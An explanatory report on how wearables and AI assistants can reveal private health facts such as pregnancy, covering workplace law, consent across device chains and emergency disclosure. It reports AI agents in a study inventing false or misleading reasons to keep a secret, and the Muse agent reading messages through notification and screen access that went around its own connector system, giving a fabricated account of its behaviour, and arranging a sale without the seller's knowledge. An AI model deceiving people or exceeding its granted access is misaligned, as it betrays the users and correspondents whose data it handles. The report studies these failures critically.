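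Reviews of particular fields reached similar conclusions. Devkota and Sharma, in *Wearable sensors for respiratory protection in occupational settings*, found that only a few breathing sensors suit workplaces and that the technology needs more testing in real workplaces. *Wearables in Healthcare Organizations* covers 32 studies, most of which tested whether staff could use the devices at all, but its few randomised trials reported better workload management and earlier detection of patients who were getting worse.

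The devices may still reduce serious accidents, despite the missing evidence. Such accidents are rare, so researchers would have to follow many workers for years to detect a reduction. Meanwhile, employers can often choose a sensor that measures the hazard instead of the worker. A gas detector on Ana's jacket would warn her about dangerous gas in a warehouse without recording anything about her pregnancy.

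Heat is harder to handle this way, because people in the same room can react to it very differently. Suppose Ana's employer gives staff who visit its warehouses a wristband that measures pulse and skin temperature, both of which can change in pregnancy. The wristband might repeatedly report that Ana is under strain when her colleagues are not. If the alert goes only to her, she can rest or drink water. But Mendes and colleagues found that some systems also alert supervisors. Ana's supervisor might then wonder why the heat affects her more than her colleagues.

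A location badge could also record signs of an employee's health. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights describes an employee with a stomach condition whose tracker shows long or frequent visits to the toilet. The employer, unaware of the condition, might discipline the employee for taking too many breaks. Pregnancy can make toilet visits more frequent too.

Wellness schemes usually come with a different promise, such as better fitness or cheaper health insurance. Even a scheme that gives managers only team averages can reveal one person's data. Suppose Ana's team of six has an average resting pulse of 66 beats a minute. She then leaves the scheme, and the average for the other five, whose pulses have not changed, is 64. Her manager can work out her pulse:

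6 × 66 − 5 × 64 = 76

A pulse of 76 is weak evidence of pregnancy, but it could add to what the manager already suspects from Ana's absences.

### A personal assistant with access to work accounts

Ana might connect her own assistant to her work email and chat so that it can answer routine questions. It would then have information about her pregnancy from her private life while writing to people who do not know about it. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company to test how personal agents handle a secret when colleagues press them for reasons.

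In the simulation, agents used the chat service Slack to divide up a team's work. Two data scientists had told friends in private messages that they would not work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them. One of them had to join Bob's task, and the other could take a different one. Their agents could read the private messages but had instructions not to reveal or hint at anything in them. The agent chairing the discussion kept asking for "the actual obstacle".

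The researchers ran 140 of these agents on seven open-weight models. Of the 135 that tried to avoid Bob's task, 41 disclosed that he was the reason, mostly in a channel that Bob could read. Only five mentioned the harassment or a threat to resign. In a typical message, the agent wrote that "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me". The pairing was with Bob, so everyone could tell whom the employee wanted to avoid.

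The open-weight models' written reasoning helps explain this. Before posting, agents tended to check whether a message contained Bob's name or described an incident, but they did not check what a reader could infer from it. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake if her manager asked for volunteers for a year-long project. It might reply, "Ana can't travel after March, but should be available again next winter." Many managers would guess that she is pregnant, even though the message doesn't mention it.

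Clearer instructions reduced disclosure, but agents often replaced the secret with a misleading explanation:

| Instruction about confidentiality | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% |

Some agents invented a reason, such as the employee being especially suited to the other task. Others presented a true but irrelevant reason as the real one. Instructing the agents never to lie on the employee's behalf did not reduce the rate of false claims. An assistant that hides Ana's pregnancy may therefore falsely tell her manager that she has a training course in March, and she may not know about this claim if he asks her about the course.

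Two models from American companies behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 rarely disclosed the secret but often misled people. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed it more often, and 11 of its 20 agents said nothing deceptive. These results come from one scenario, which Taraz and colleagues designed so that an agent could not do all three of the following: be honest, keep the secret and get the task its employee wanted. Most questions at work put much less pressure on an assistant, so the percentages do not show how often this would happen to Ana.

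Other people's assistants can also infer things about Ana. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a model found a calendar entry that contained a person's name and the word "Ultrasound", and suggested a possible pregnancy. The user summarised the inference as "my sister in law is pregnant". If a colleague offers to drive Ana to her scan and writes "Ana ultrasound" in his calendar, his assistant can make the same inference, whatever settings Ana has chosen on her own assistant.

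### European and British rules at work

An employer in the European Union usually cannot rely on Ana's consent to monitor her. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. In Opinion 2/2017, the EU's data protection authorities called consent "highly unlikely" to be a legal basis at work unless employees can refuse without harm to themselves. According to Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2018), employers can sometimes rely on the employment contract or on their legitimate interests instead. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that consent must also be specific and that an employee can withdraw it at any time.

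A signed wristband form is therefore weak evidence that Ana consented freely. The employer has a better case if the scheme is optional and nobody treats her differently for refusing. That is hard to ensure when a manager can see who is wearing a wristband.

Article 88 of the GDPR also lets each member state adopt more specific rules for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements, including those between an employer and a works council. These rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly when employers use monitoring systems or companies in the same group share data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national provision that only repeats the GDPR does not count as a more specific rule. The country and what Ana's works council has agreed can therefore affect whether her employer may use the wristband and who may see its readings.

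Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* sets out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power in these places.

The European Commission reads the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, because general wellbeing does not qualify. The ban does not cover systems that detect pain or fatigue, since these are physical states and not emotions.

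The ban would do little to protect Ana's secret. Pregnancy is not an emotion, so the ban does not cover a system that infers it from her pulse. According to the law firm CMS, the ban also does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data. An assistant could tell Ana's manager that her emails sound anxious without breaching the ban, although the GDPR would still apply.

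According to *Workplace wearables* (Nordqvist, 2026), Britain's Information Commissioner's Office also considers consent rarely appropriate between employer and employee. Employers must show that health monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and they need a lawful basis and an additional condition for using health data. The regulator is reviewing this guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so the details may change.

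### American limits on medical enquiries

In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) allows an employer to require a medical examination, or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, only if this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rule protects every employee, disabled or not. There are exceptions for monitoring that federal safety law requires, for some public safety jobs such as firefighting, and for voluntary health programmes.

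The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, applied them to wearables in a fact sheet, *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024). In one example, an employer orders a worker to wear a watch that records his vital signs and gait. Recording this data may be a medical examination, and the exception for voluntary programmes does not apply because the worker has no choice.

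In another example, almost identical to Ana's case, an employer infers from heart rate, fatigue or temperature that an employee is pregnant, then fires her or puts her on unpaid leave against her will. The EEOC warned that this could break discrimination law even if the employer had collected the data legally, and could separately breach the duty to keep medical information confidential. It also warned that if a location tracker shows that an employee spent lunch at a dialysis centre with a parent, questions about the visit could unlawfully elicit the family's medical history.

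The EEOC published the fact sheet in December 2024 and removed it from its website in early 2025, so employers have no current EEOC guidance written specifically for wearables. Removing the fact sheet did not change the statutes it explained. In April 2026, the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights found little or no case law on wearables, but it still advises congressional employers that requiring employees to use a health wearable may count as a medical examination.

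These limits apply more clearly to a wristband than to an assistant. If the work assistant mentions Ana's scan in a summary, her manager learns about it without examining her or asking her anything. As the office describes it, the ADA's confidentiality rule covers medical information from a permitted examination or enquiry, so it may not cover a fact the manager learned by accident.

Ana would then depend mainly on the rules about what her manager does next. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether language models follow US employment law, reproduces part of the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which requires employers to treat pregnant women the same as other people with a similar ability to work. If Ana's manager leaves her off a project because she is pregnant, he may break this law. To prove it, she would probably have to show that he knew or suspected she was pregnant, which is difficult if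 he found out from a summary she never saw.

The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act may also entitle Ana to an exemption from a compulsory wearable. But to request the exemption under the Act, she would have to tell her employer that she is pregnant.

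## Can people consent to data flowing from device to device?

Ana is freer to refuse at home than at work. She chose her watch and her personal assistant, and nobody will discipline her for turning off a setting. But each permission usually covers one link between two devices or companies, and the harm may come several links later. Ana can agree to every link without anyone asking her whether an assistant is allowed to work out that she is pregnant.

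### Following one heartbeat

Suppose Ana pairs her watch with her phone over Bluetooth by confirming a code. Pairing creates an encrypted connection between the two devices, but it does not limit what the phone's apps do with the pulse readings from her watch.

The watch maker's app saves the reading on the phone and usually copies it to the maker's cloud, which Ana agreed to when she opened an account. If her assistant requests access to the phone's health store, the operating system shows her a list of data types, and she can allow heart rate but refuse sleep. On an iPhone, the prompt includes the developer's explanation of why the app requests the data, but iOS cannot make the developer abide by it once the data has left the phone. Apple also hides refusals from apps, since a refusal could itself be a clue about the user's health. If Ana refuses to share her cycle data, the assistant finds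 no entries, as if she had never recorded any.

The assistant may instead get the reading from the watch maker's cloud. Ana signs in to her account there and approves a list of data types, and the maker gives the assistant a token, a digital key that may work for months without another prompt. Email accounts need a similar approval. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, examined a viral claim that Google had given its AI access to everyone's email, and found that users must first give Gemini Deep Research permission to connect to Gmail. That single approval can cover years of messages.

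Later, Ana asks the assistant to book an exercise class through an outside service, and the assistant asks for permission to use that service's connector. If she approves, it might request a "gentle class, no lying on the back", which reveals more to the booking company than her pulse would.

| Step | Permission | What Ana decides | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch to phone | Pairing | Which phone may connect | Which apps use the reading, and why |
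| Phone to maker's cloud | Account terms | Whether to open an account | Later purposes and partner companies |
| Phone to assistant | Operating-system prompt | Which data types the app may read | How long it keeps them and what it combines them with |
| Cloud to assistant | Account authorisation | Which account and data types to share | The same, often for months |
| Assistant to outside service | Connector approval | Whether the assistant may use the service | What the request contains and where the service sends it |

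These permission prompts cover what data the assistant receives, but not what it may infer from that data. If Ana shares her heart rate to get comments on her running, nothing in the permission stops the assistant from also using it to guess whether she is pregnant.

According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can give Muse read-only access to a service and limit a permission to a particular task. These controls mostly restrict what Muse does and have little effect on what it infers from data it can already read.

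### The legal tests

Tapping "Allow" gives an app technical access, but the company behind the app may still lack valid legal consent. Under the EU and UK GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Consent to the use of health data must also be explicit. The company or body that decides why and how to use the data (the controller) must be able to prove that it has consent. Companies can sometimes rely on a legal basis other than consent.

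Consent is freely given only if Ana can refuse without being put at a disadvantage. If the watch maker refused to show her pulse unless she let it train AI models on her readings, her consent would probably not be freely given, because a watch can show a pulse without that training. Consent must also be specific, so she should be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. European regulators have criticised "improving users' experience" as too vague a purpose.

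To give informed consent, Ana needs to know at least who will use which data and for what purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says that if several companies want to rely on the same consent, the request should name all of them. An assistant with an open-ended list of connectors can't easily do this, because Ana may add the booking service a year after she agreed to share her pulse.

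Consent also requires a clear action. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not enough. Explicit consent is stricter and requires an express statement, such as "I agree that this assistant may use my heart rate to look for signs of pregnancy". Tapping "Allow" beneath the words "heart rate" falls well short of such a statement.

### Rules for the device and its data

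Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read information already on it, to get the user's consent. Most people know this rule from cookie banners, but it also covers apps and information that isn't personal. Consent isn't required when the access is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested, or when its only purpose is to transmit a communication.

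If Ana asks her assistant for this morning's pulse, the assistant has to read it from her phone, so this rule requires no further consent. Reading her pulse every week to look for a pregnancy she never asked about is hard to call strictly necessary, and so is reading it for advertising. Once the reading is in the watch maker's cloud, passing it on falls mainly under the GDPR.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of a connected product require the company holding its data to share it with a third party. The sharing must be free for the user and, where technically feasible, continuous and in real time. Ana could therefore have her pulse readings sent to an assistant whose maker has no agreement with the watch company.

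The assistant's provider could then use the readings only for purposes it had agreed with Ana. It could not use them to profile her unless the service she requested needed this, and it could pass them to another company only under a contract with her. The Act also bars the largest platforms, which the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", from receiving data through this right. Meta is one of them, so Ana could not use the right to send her readings to Muse. The watch maker could, however, offer a connection voluntarily. The right covers the readings, but generally not what a company has worked out from them, such as a pregnancy score.

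The Data Act gives these rights to the product's owner or renter, who may not be the person wearing it. If Ana's employer owns her wristband, the employer may count as the user, but it would still need a valid basis under the GDPR to obtain her personal data.

### 360 decisions

Suppose a company tried to satisfy the law by asking Ana about everything separately. She has six devices or services: her watch, her phone, the watch maker's cloud, her personal assistant, her employer's assistant and the transit app. Each could send data to the other five, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 directed flows. If there are four types of data (pulse, sleep, location and calendar) and three purposes (answering her requests, personalising later answers and training models), the number of decisions is:

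30 × 4 × 3 = 360

A user with six devices would face 360 decisions about data flows, which would take her an hour at ten seconds each. A seventh device would add 12 flows and 144 decisions. Many of the flows will never happen, since a transit app doesn't need to send calendar entries to a watch, but if only one in ten is realistic, she would still have 36 of the original 360 decisions to make.

Even all 360 answers would not cover aggregation, the combining of different types of data. Ana may be happy for her assistant to have either her pulse or her location, but not both. Four types of data can form 11 combinations of two or more, but the usual list of switches only lets her accept or refuse each type separately.

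### What people know when they agree

Privacy policies are supposed to explain what the prompts leave out. *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 17 wearable makers. They averaged 6,113 words, or about 25 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The shortest, Apple's, had 4,408 words, and the longest, from the fitness-band maker WHOOP, had 12,125. Companies typically revised their policies every 9 to 15 months, so users would have to reread them that often to stay informed.

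The researchers rated each policy on 24 criteria. They judged 76 per cent of the companies high-risk for failing to report properly on requests from governments and others for user data, and 41 per cent high-risk for their default privacy settings. Companies did better in other areas, such as letting users obtain their own data, where 71 per cent were rated low-risk. The ratings cover the companies' global policies, not the extra terms that some have for places such as the EU. A company may also behave better or worse than its policy.

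Many users don't know what happens to their data. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* (Pergolizzi, LeQuang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 53 per cent of 106 users did not know how their device transmitted, stored or handled their personal information, and 57 per cent did not know whom to ask about it. The survey dates from 2020 and used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so it is weak evidence about wearable users in general. Another study in the review, more relevant to linked devices, found that 28 of 150 wearable apps let sensitive information flow between apps, and that two-thirds of 63 users surveyed did not know this kind of sharing between devices was possible.

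People also find it hard to foresee what software can infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts that each let a language model infer one of eight facts about the writer, such as age, income or relationship status. Participants did little better than chance at judging which fact it was. When told the answer and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded in only 28 per cent of cases.

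Participants most often paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Ana hides little by changing "no sushi for me until October" to "I can't have raw fish before autumn". Removing detail, as in "I'm avoiding some foods", worked better. The study used invented online comments, not sensor data, but an ordinary person can probably tell even less from a pulse trace about what a model could infer from it.

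More detailed choices may help, though the evidence is limited. In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) gave seven heart patients aged 55 to 74 two prototype consent forms on a phone. One showed the recipients and purposes on a single screen. The other let patients choose, over several screens, which recipient got which data.

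The forms did not differ significantly in workload, ease of use or willingness to share. On average, patients rated their control over their information higher with the single screen (5.62 out of 7, against 4.86), but with seven people this could easily be chance. In interviews, most preferred the longer form but wanted to spend little effort on it, which the researchers call a "control-burden paradox". Patients wanted detailed control over what insurers and policymakers received, and were content with shortcuts for doctors and researchers. All seven already tracked their own health, and the test involved far fewer choices than a real assistant would.

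### When Muse read private messages

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was messaging his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification. It suggested that the conversation would make a good column and mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reported that Aten had never asked for this and remembered refusing Muse access to his messages.

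Meta denied that its AI agent Muse had read users' private messages without permission. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), the company said Mac users must turn on two settings before Muse can read their messages: Muse's messages connector and Full Disk Access, a macOS permission to read files belonging to other apps. Aten had written in an article that Full Disk Access was off.

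In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) tested part of Meta's account by writing code that tried to open the Mac's message database. macOS blocked it. An attempt through another app produced a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece was fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission, but could not determine what had happened on Aten's computer. Muse's own account did not help, because its first explanation was fabricated.

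Two months later, a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), found evidence of another route. Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on the encrypted messaging service Signal. She was sure she had not given it access to other apps. Reuters then tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. On an Android phone, Muse bypassed its own connector system and read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides to help disabled people operate their computers. The same requests failed on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

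This could also explain Aten's experience. Meta's denial and Reece's test both concerned the file where a Mac stores messages, but an app that can see the screen can read messages displayed there without that file. Nobody has shown that Muse did this on Aten's computer.

Meta says users grant all these permissions themselves. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, quotes the company as saying that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice in a settings screen, and that notification access on Android is opt-in. One employee had found notification access switched on by default, but employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

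Someone who lets an agent see notifications may not realise that it can then read encrypted chats. If they don't, their permission is weak evidence of specific, informed consent. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over how agents use their data.

### What withdrawal can undo

If Ana changes her mind, she can turn off her assistant's access to her heart rate. This stops the assistant from getting new readings but does not delete the ones it has already copied. Under the GDPR, she can ask a company to erase data it held because of her consent, provided it has no other legal ground for keeping it. If the company erases the data, it must normally tell anyone it shared the data with. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

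| What exists | Can withdrawal undo it? |
|---|---|
| Future readings | Yes, once she turns off access |
| Stored copies | Yes, if every company with a copy deletes it |
| A note in the assistant's memory | Only if someone finds the note and deletes it |
| A model trained on her data | Rarely, because removing its influence may require retraining |
| A message to her manager | No |

Notes in an assistant's memory are easy to miss. Suppose the assistant uses pulse readings from Ana's watch on 20 March to conclude that she may be pregnant, and saves a note to avoid recommending certain painkillers. She disconnects the watch on 25 March, and the provider deletes the readings 30 days later. The note stays because nothing in it connects it to the watch. It is still Ana's personal data, so she can demand its deletion, but only if she knows it exists.

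Withdrawing consent can also have limited effect in companies' products. In July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, which could generate pictures from photos on public Instagram accounts. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, notes that withdrawing consent did not remove pictures the tool had already made. Meta also told PolitiFact that its AI may still use a person's past public data after they delete their account. Users often expect these steps to do more. Wang and colleagues cite research in which many people misunderstood what happens when they delete data or opt out of model training.

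### People who never agreed

When Muse read the Signal message, the employee's sister had no say. Even if the employee had agreed, she could not have consented for her sister. The same is true of Aten's co-host and editor, and of anyone who writes to a person whose assistant reads the inbox. A company that processes these people's data needs a legal basis other than consent, because asking every correspondent in advance would be impractical.

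Meta let people use photos from public accounts in Muse Image by default, and did not tell the account holders when someone used their photos. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a CNET reporter who took less than a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate. The colleague did not know until somebody told her. Meta removed the feature from Instagram three days after launch. People whom a stranger's camera records in the street have even less chance to object than she did, because they have no account setting to change.

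People can still have clear views about what others' assistants should share. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 Americans to imagine themselves as the sender of a private fact, the recipient or the person it concerned. For each of ten scenarios drawn from 60, participants saw nine versions of the message that varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. One participant imagined a friend's agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent trauma. This participant accepted general versions but not more detailed ones.

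Across the scenarios, participants were less willing to accept names and other identifiers in messages sent by an AI agent than in messages sent by a person. If Ana lets a friend share her news, that permission may therefore not extend to the friend's assistant. The scenarios were hypothetical and all broke ordinary privacy norms, so the study provides little evidence about routine messages.

### Broad, granular and delegated consent

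With broad consent, Ana would say yes once, for example to "health and wellbeing support". This takes seconds and lets an assistant respond to needs nobody listed in advance. But people who agree this way may change their minds when they see the details. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which Android users withdrew consent much more often when apps asked for detailed data as they ran than when apps asked for broad permission at installation. Broad consent is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific.

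Granular consent fits that requirement better and suits the heart patients' wish to treat insurers differently from doctors. But it becomes more burdensome with every device, and extra settings will not help people make better decisions about inferences they cannot predict.

An assistant could instead decide for Ana, following rules she has set. Pakianathan and colleagues suggest automatic defaults based on how much a person trusts each recipient, which people might adjust by talking to an AI system. This would save effort, but the assistant may misread the rules or the situation. When Muse gave a seller's home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer, it had also agreed a price and arranged the pickup without the seller realising. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted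 on authorisation it already had. Reuters found that Meta's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does. The seller could therefore bear the consequences either way.

Consent that an assistant gives on Ana's behalf is also legally uncertain. The GDPR requires consent to indicate the person's own wishes, and a general instruction Ana gave months earlier may not show what she wants now. The assistant's maker may have its own interest in whether the assistant consents, particularly if it trains models on her data.

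Because of these problems, some people want fixed limits that apply whatever a user has agreed to. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that people cannot manage their privacy one company at a time, partly because harm often comes from combining data they released separately. But he also warned that overriding people's choices can be paternalistic. A ban on assistants inferring pregnancy would protect Ana from her manager, but it would also stop her own assistant from warning her about an unsafe medicine.

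Limiting who can receive data and how they can use it avoids much of this difficulty. Ana's assistant would be allowed to infer her pregnancy to check her medicines, but not to pass the inference to an employer, an insurer or an advertiser. The EU's European Health Data Space similarly bars insurers from using shared health records to set premiums. The case for such limits is strongest where people cannot foresee the result of agreeing, which the evidence on inference suggests is common. The limits would need exceptions, such as for emergencies in which waiting for consent could be fatal.

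Fixed limits would also leave Ana fewer decisions. If they blocked data flows between her employer's assistant and her other five devices and services, and banned the use of her data for training, she would face 160 decisions instead of 360, covering 20 flows and two purposes. Sensible defaults could settle most of those, such as whether the watch may send her pulse to her phone. Her assistant would then need to ask her only about sharing she might not expect, such as telling a booking company why she wants a gentle class.

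## When may an assistant disclose data in an emergency?

If Ana falls and loses consciousness while working in a warehouse, she can't say what data her watch may share, and she could die if it waits for her consent. Privacy law therefore makes exceptions for emergency disclosure, which means sharing personal data without fresh consent because someone's life or safety appears to be at risk. How much an exception should allow depends on what the data reveals and who receives it. For example, a watch that calls an ambulance reveals a location and a possible injury, while a company that reports a conversation to the police may reveal thoughts the user never meant anyone to read.

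| Flow | What triggers it | What the recipient gets | Recipient | Can the user stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device calls for help | A fall, crash or lost pulse, and no response from the wearer | An automated message, a location and sometimes medical details | Emergency services | Yes, during a countdown |
| An alert to a contact | An emergency call or a missed check-in | The event and a location, sometimes updated live | People the user chose | Usually, by cancelling the message or turning off sharing |
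| A company reports a conversation unasked | The company's own judgement that someone is in danger | All or part of the conversation, and account details | Police | No |
| A company answers an urgent request | An authority says that a life is at risk | What the company accepts is relevant | The authority that asked | No |

Users can turn off the first two data flows in advance. In the other two, the company decides whether to disclose the data, and users may not find out until the police arrive.

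### When a device calls for help

Google's Pixel Watch can call emergency services when it stops detecting a pulse. According to Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the instructions for this feature, the watch first spends up to 20 seconds checking that it is on a still wrist and that a stronger light also finds no pulse. Then it vibrates and asks if the wearer is okay. After 15 seconds without an answer, it sounds an alarm and starts a 20-second countdown. Moving the wrist cancels the first stage, but only a tap cancels the countdown. If nobody taps, the watch calls and plays a message reporting a lost pulse, an unresponsive wearer and an approximate location.

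If an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and the wearer is still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown before calling emergency services. Apple's *Safety Features & Privacy* explains that the call gives the wearer's coordinates even if they have turned off Location Services. Users can also enter their medications, allergies and conditions in the Medical ID, a page in the Health app. According to Apple's *Set up your Medical ID in the Health app on your iPhone*, however, the device sends this page to emergency services only if the user has turned on "Share During Emergency Call", which works in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland.

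After the call, the Apple Watch sends the wearer's emergency contacts a message with the wearer's location and a note that it detected a hard fall, unless the wearer cancels within ten seconds. Pixel watches can share a live location with chosen contacts until the wearer stops sharing. They also have a timer, called Safety Check, for situations such as walking home alone. If the wearer does not confirm in time that they are safe, the watch shares their location. Ana should check who is on her list, because a colleague she added years ago might still get these messages.

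Some AI companies also send alerts because of what a user writes. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, distinguish reports to the police from alerts to guardians, a contact the user has named or crisis support services. OpenAI and Meta have stated publicly which conversations can lead to such alerts and who reviews them. These alerts are more likely to lead to care than to prosecution, but they could do harm if the recipient is the person the user was writing about.

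### False alarms among a million wearers

Automatic calls can waste emergency services' time. In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, published in Nature, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Google's pulse-detection feature made one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 years of use. It detected 67.23 per cent of simulated cardiac arrests. The researchers simulated arrests by stopping the blood flow to volunteers' arms, because real arrests are too rare to wait for.

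To estimate how many calls would be right, one also needs the number of real arrests. McBride, Poel and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Patterns in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcome*, counted 81.3 per 100,000 adults a year in Seattle and the surrounding county, including only patients whom ambulance crews treated. For one million adults who wear the watch all year, this gives:

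False calls: 1,000,000 ÷ 21.67 ≈ 46,100

Real arrests: 1,000,000 × 81.3 ÷ 100,000 = 813

Arrests detected: 813 × 0.6723 ≈ 547

Share of calls that are right: 547 ÷ (547 + 46,100) ≈ 1.2 per cent

About one call in 85 would therefore be for a real cardiac arrest. The table shows how this proportion changes with other published rates. The European rate, from the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, measures attempted resuscitations among people of all ages.

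| Rates used | Real arrests | Detected | False calls | Share of calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, all adults | 813 | 547 | 46,100 | 1.2% |
| Seattle, ages 18 to 64 | 455 | 306 | 46,100 | 0.7% |
| Europe, 56 per 100,000 | 560 | 376 | 46,100 | 0.8% |
| Seattle, all adults, one false call per 7.75 years of use | 813 | 547 | 129,000 | 0.4% |

The last row uses the rate in Google's instructions, which comes from a single study. That rate may be the same false call divided by fewer years of use, because *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports only one false call in the full 21 years. A rate based on one event is very uncertain. If false calls occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1,200 to 257,000 false calls a year among a million wearers, so between 0.2 and 32 per cent of calls would be right.

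The detection rate is also uncertain, because a tourniquet on a healthy arm does not fully reproduce a cardiac arrest. In January 2026, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues published what they believe is the first detailed account of a smartwatch detecting a spontaneous arrest, *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*. Google has not tested its feature in pregnant people, so the two rates may not apply to Ana. The instructions mention this lack of testing, but Google's help page does not, although it lists people who should not use the feature.

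Emergency calls can be worth making even if 84 out of 85 are false. In the Seattle data, nobody witnessed about 48 per cent of cardiac arrests, or 390 of the 813, and the watch would detect about 262 of those. Shah and Sunshine put survival in Seattle at 20 per cent for witnessed arrests and 4 per cent for unwitnessed ones. If each detection helped as much as a witness does, 42 more people would survive each year, with about 1,100 false calls for each life saved.

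This probably overstates the benefit of each detection, since a watch cannot start chest compressions. Google also advises people with known heart disease, who account for many cardiac arrests, not to rely on the feature. However, the Seattle figures leave out people whom ambulance crews found too late to treat, and an earlier call might have saved some of them.

The pregnancy flag in the earlier example was right far more often, 15.5 per cent of the time, but a false emergency call reveals less because it gives a dispatcher little more than the wearer's location. The wearer can also prevent most false calls. In one of Google's studies, wearers cancelled 15 of the 16 alerts that the watch issued to check whether they were okay.

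False alarms from crash detection can overwhelm a local emergency service. MacRumors (2022) reported in December that the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, had received 71 automated crash notifications from skiers' iPhones and watches in one weekend. But a fire dispatcher told The Decatur Daily (2025) that such notifications had also led crews to people who were dead or in critical condition after crashes that nobody else had reported.

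### Constant tracking or one location

A watch can monitor the pulse constantly and detect when it stops without sending the readings anywhere. Google's detection runs entirely on the watch, which calls for help only after the wearer fails to respond. The watch can also avoid sending a continuous record of location, since an ambulance needs only one position.

Eversdijk and colleagues conclude that if the only purpose is to detect a cardiac arrest and alert responders, a company cannot justify storing the data after the event without the wearer's authorisation. They also give reasons for collecting more data, since a continuous record of movement might help predict an arrest, and live tracking may be justified for people with dementia who wander and get lost. But long-term records of sleep and activity also reveal a lot about the wearer's partner, who may never have agreed to this.

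Even a single location can reach more people than the wearer expects. In the Dutch project that Eversdijk and colleagues describe, the wearer's location would go to ambulance crews and to nearby volunteers who can give first aid. This might save the wearer's life, but a neighbour would then know about the emergency.

Europe's eCall system limits in advance the data that responders receive. EU law has required it in new models of cars and light vans since 2018. When sensors detect a serious crash, or someone in the car presses a button, the car calls 112 and sends a fixed minimum dataset. The dataset includes the time, the car's position and direction of travel, its identification number and fuel type, and whether the call was automatic. It can also include the number of people in the car, usually estimated from fastened seat belts.

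The eCall dataset has no field for the driver's name or medical history, although the vehicle number can lead to the registered keeper. The law also forbids constant tracking. The system may keep only the car's last three positions, which it needs to work out the direction of travel, and must continually delete older ones. Because the dataset is fixed, nobody has to decide at the roadside what is relevant, and a manufacturer cannot add shopping habits or a calendar to the message. But a fixed dataset may leave out something that matters, such as a pregnancy. The Medical ID partly solves this by letting people add such facts themselves.

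### When a company reports a conversation

Ambulance calls and eCall messages follow physical events, whereas a company that reports a conversation has only the user's words to judge by. Cheon and colleagues call this kind of reporting "proactive referral" and divide it into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, staff review, the report to police, and later use, for example in court. Each stage changes who has the information or what they may do with it, so each needs its own justification.

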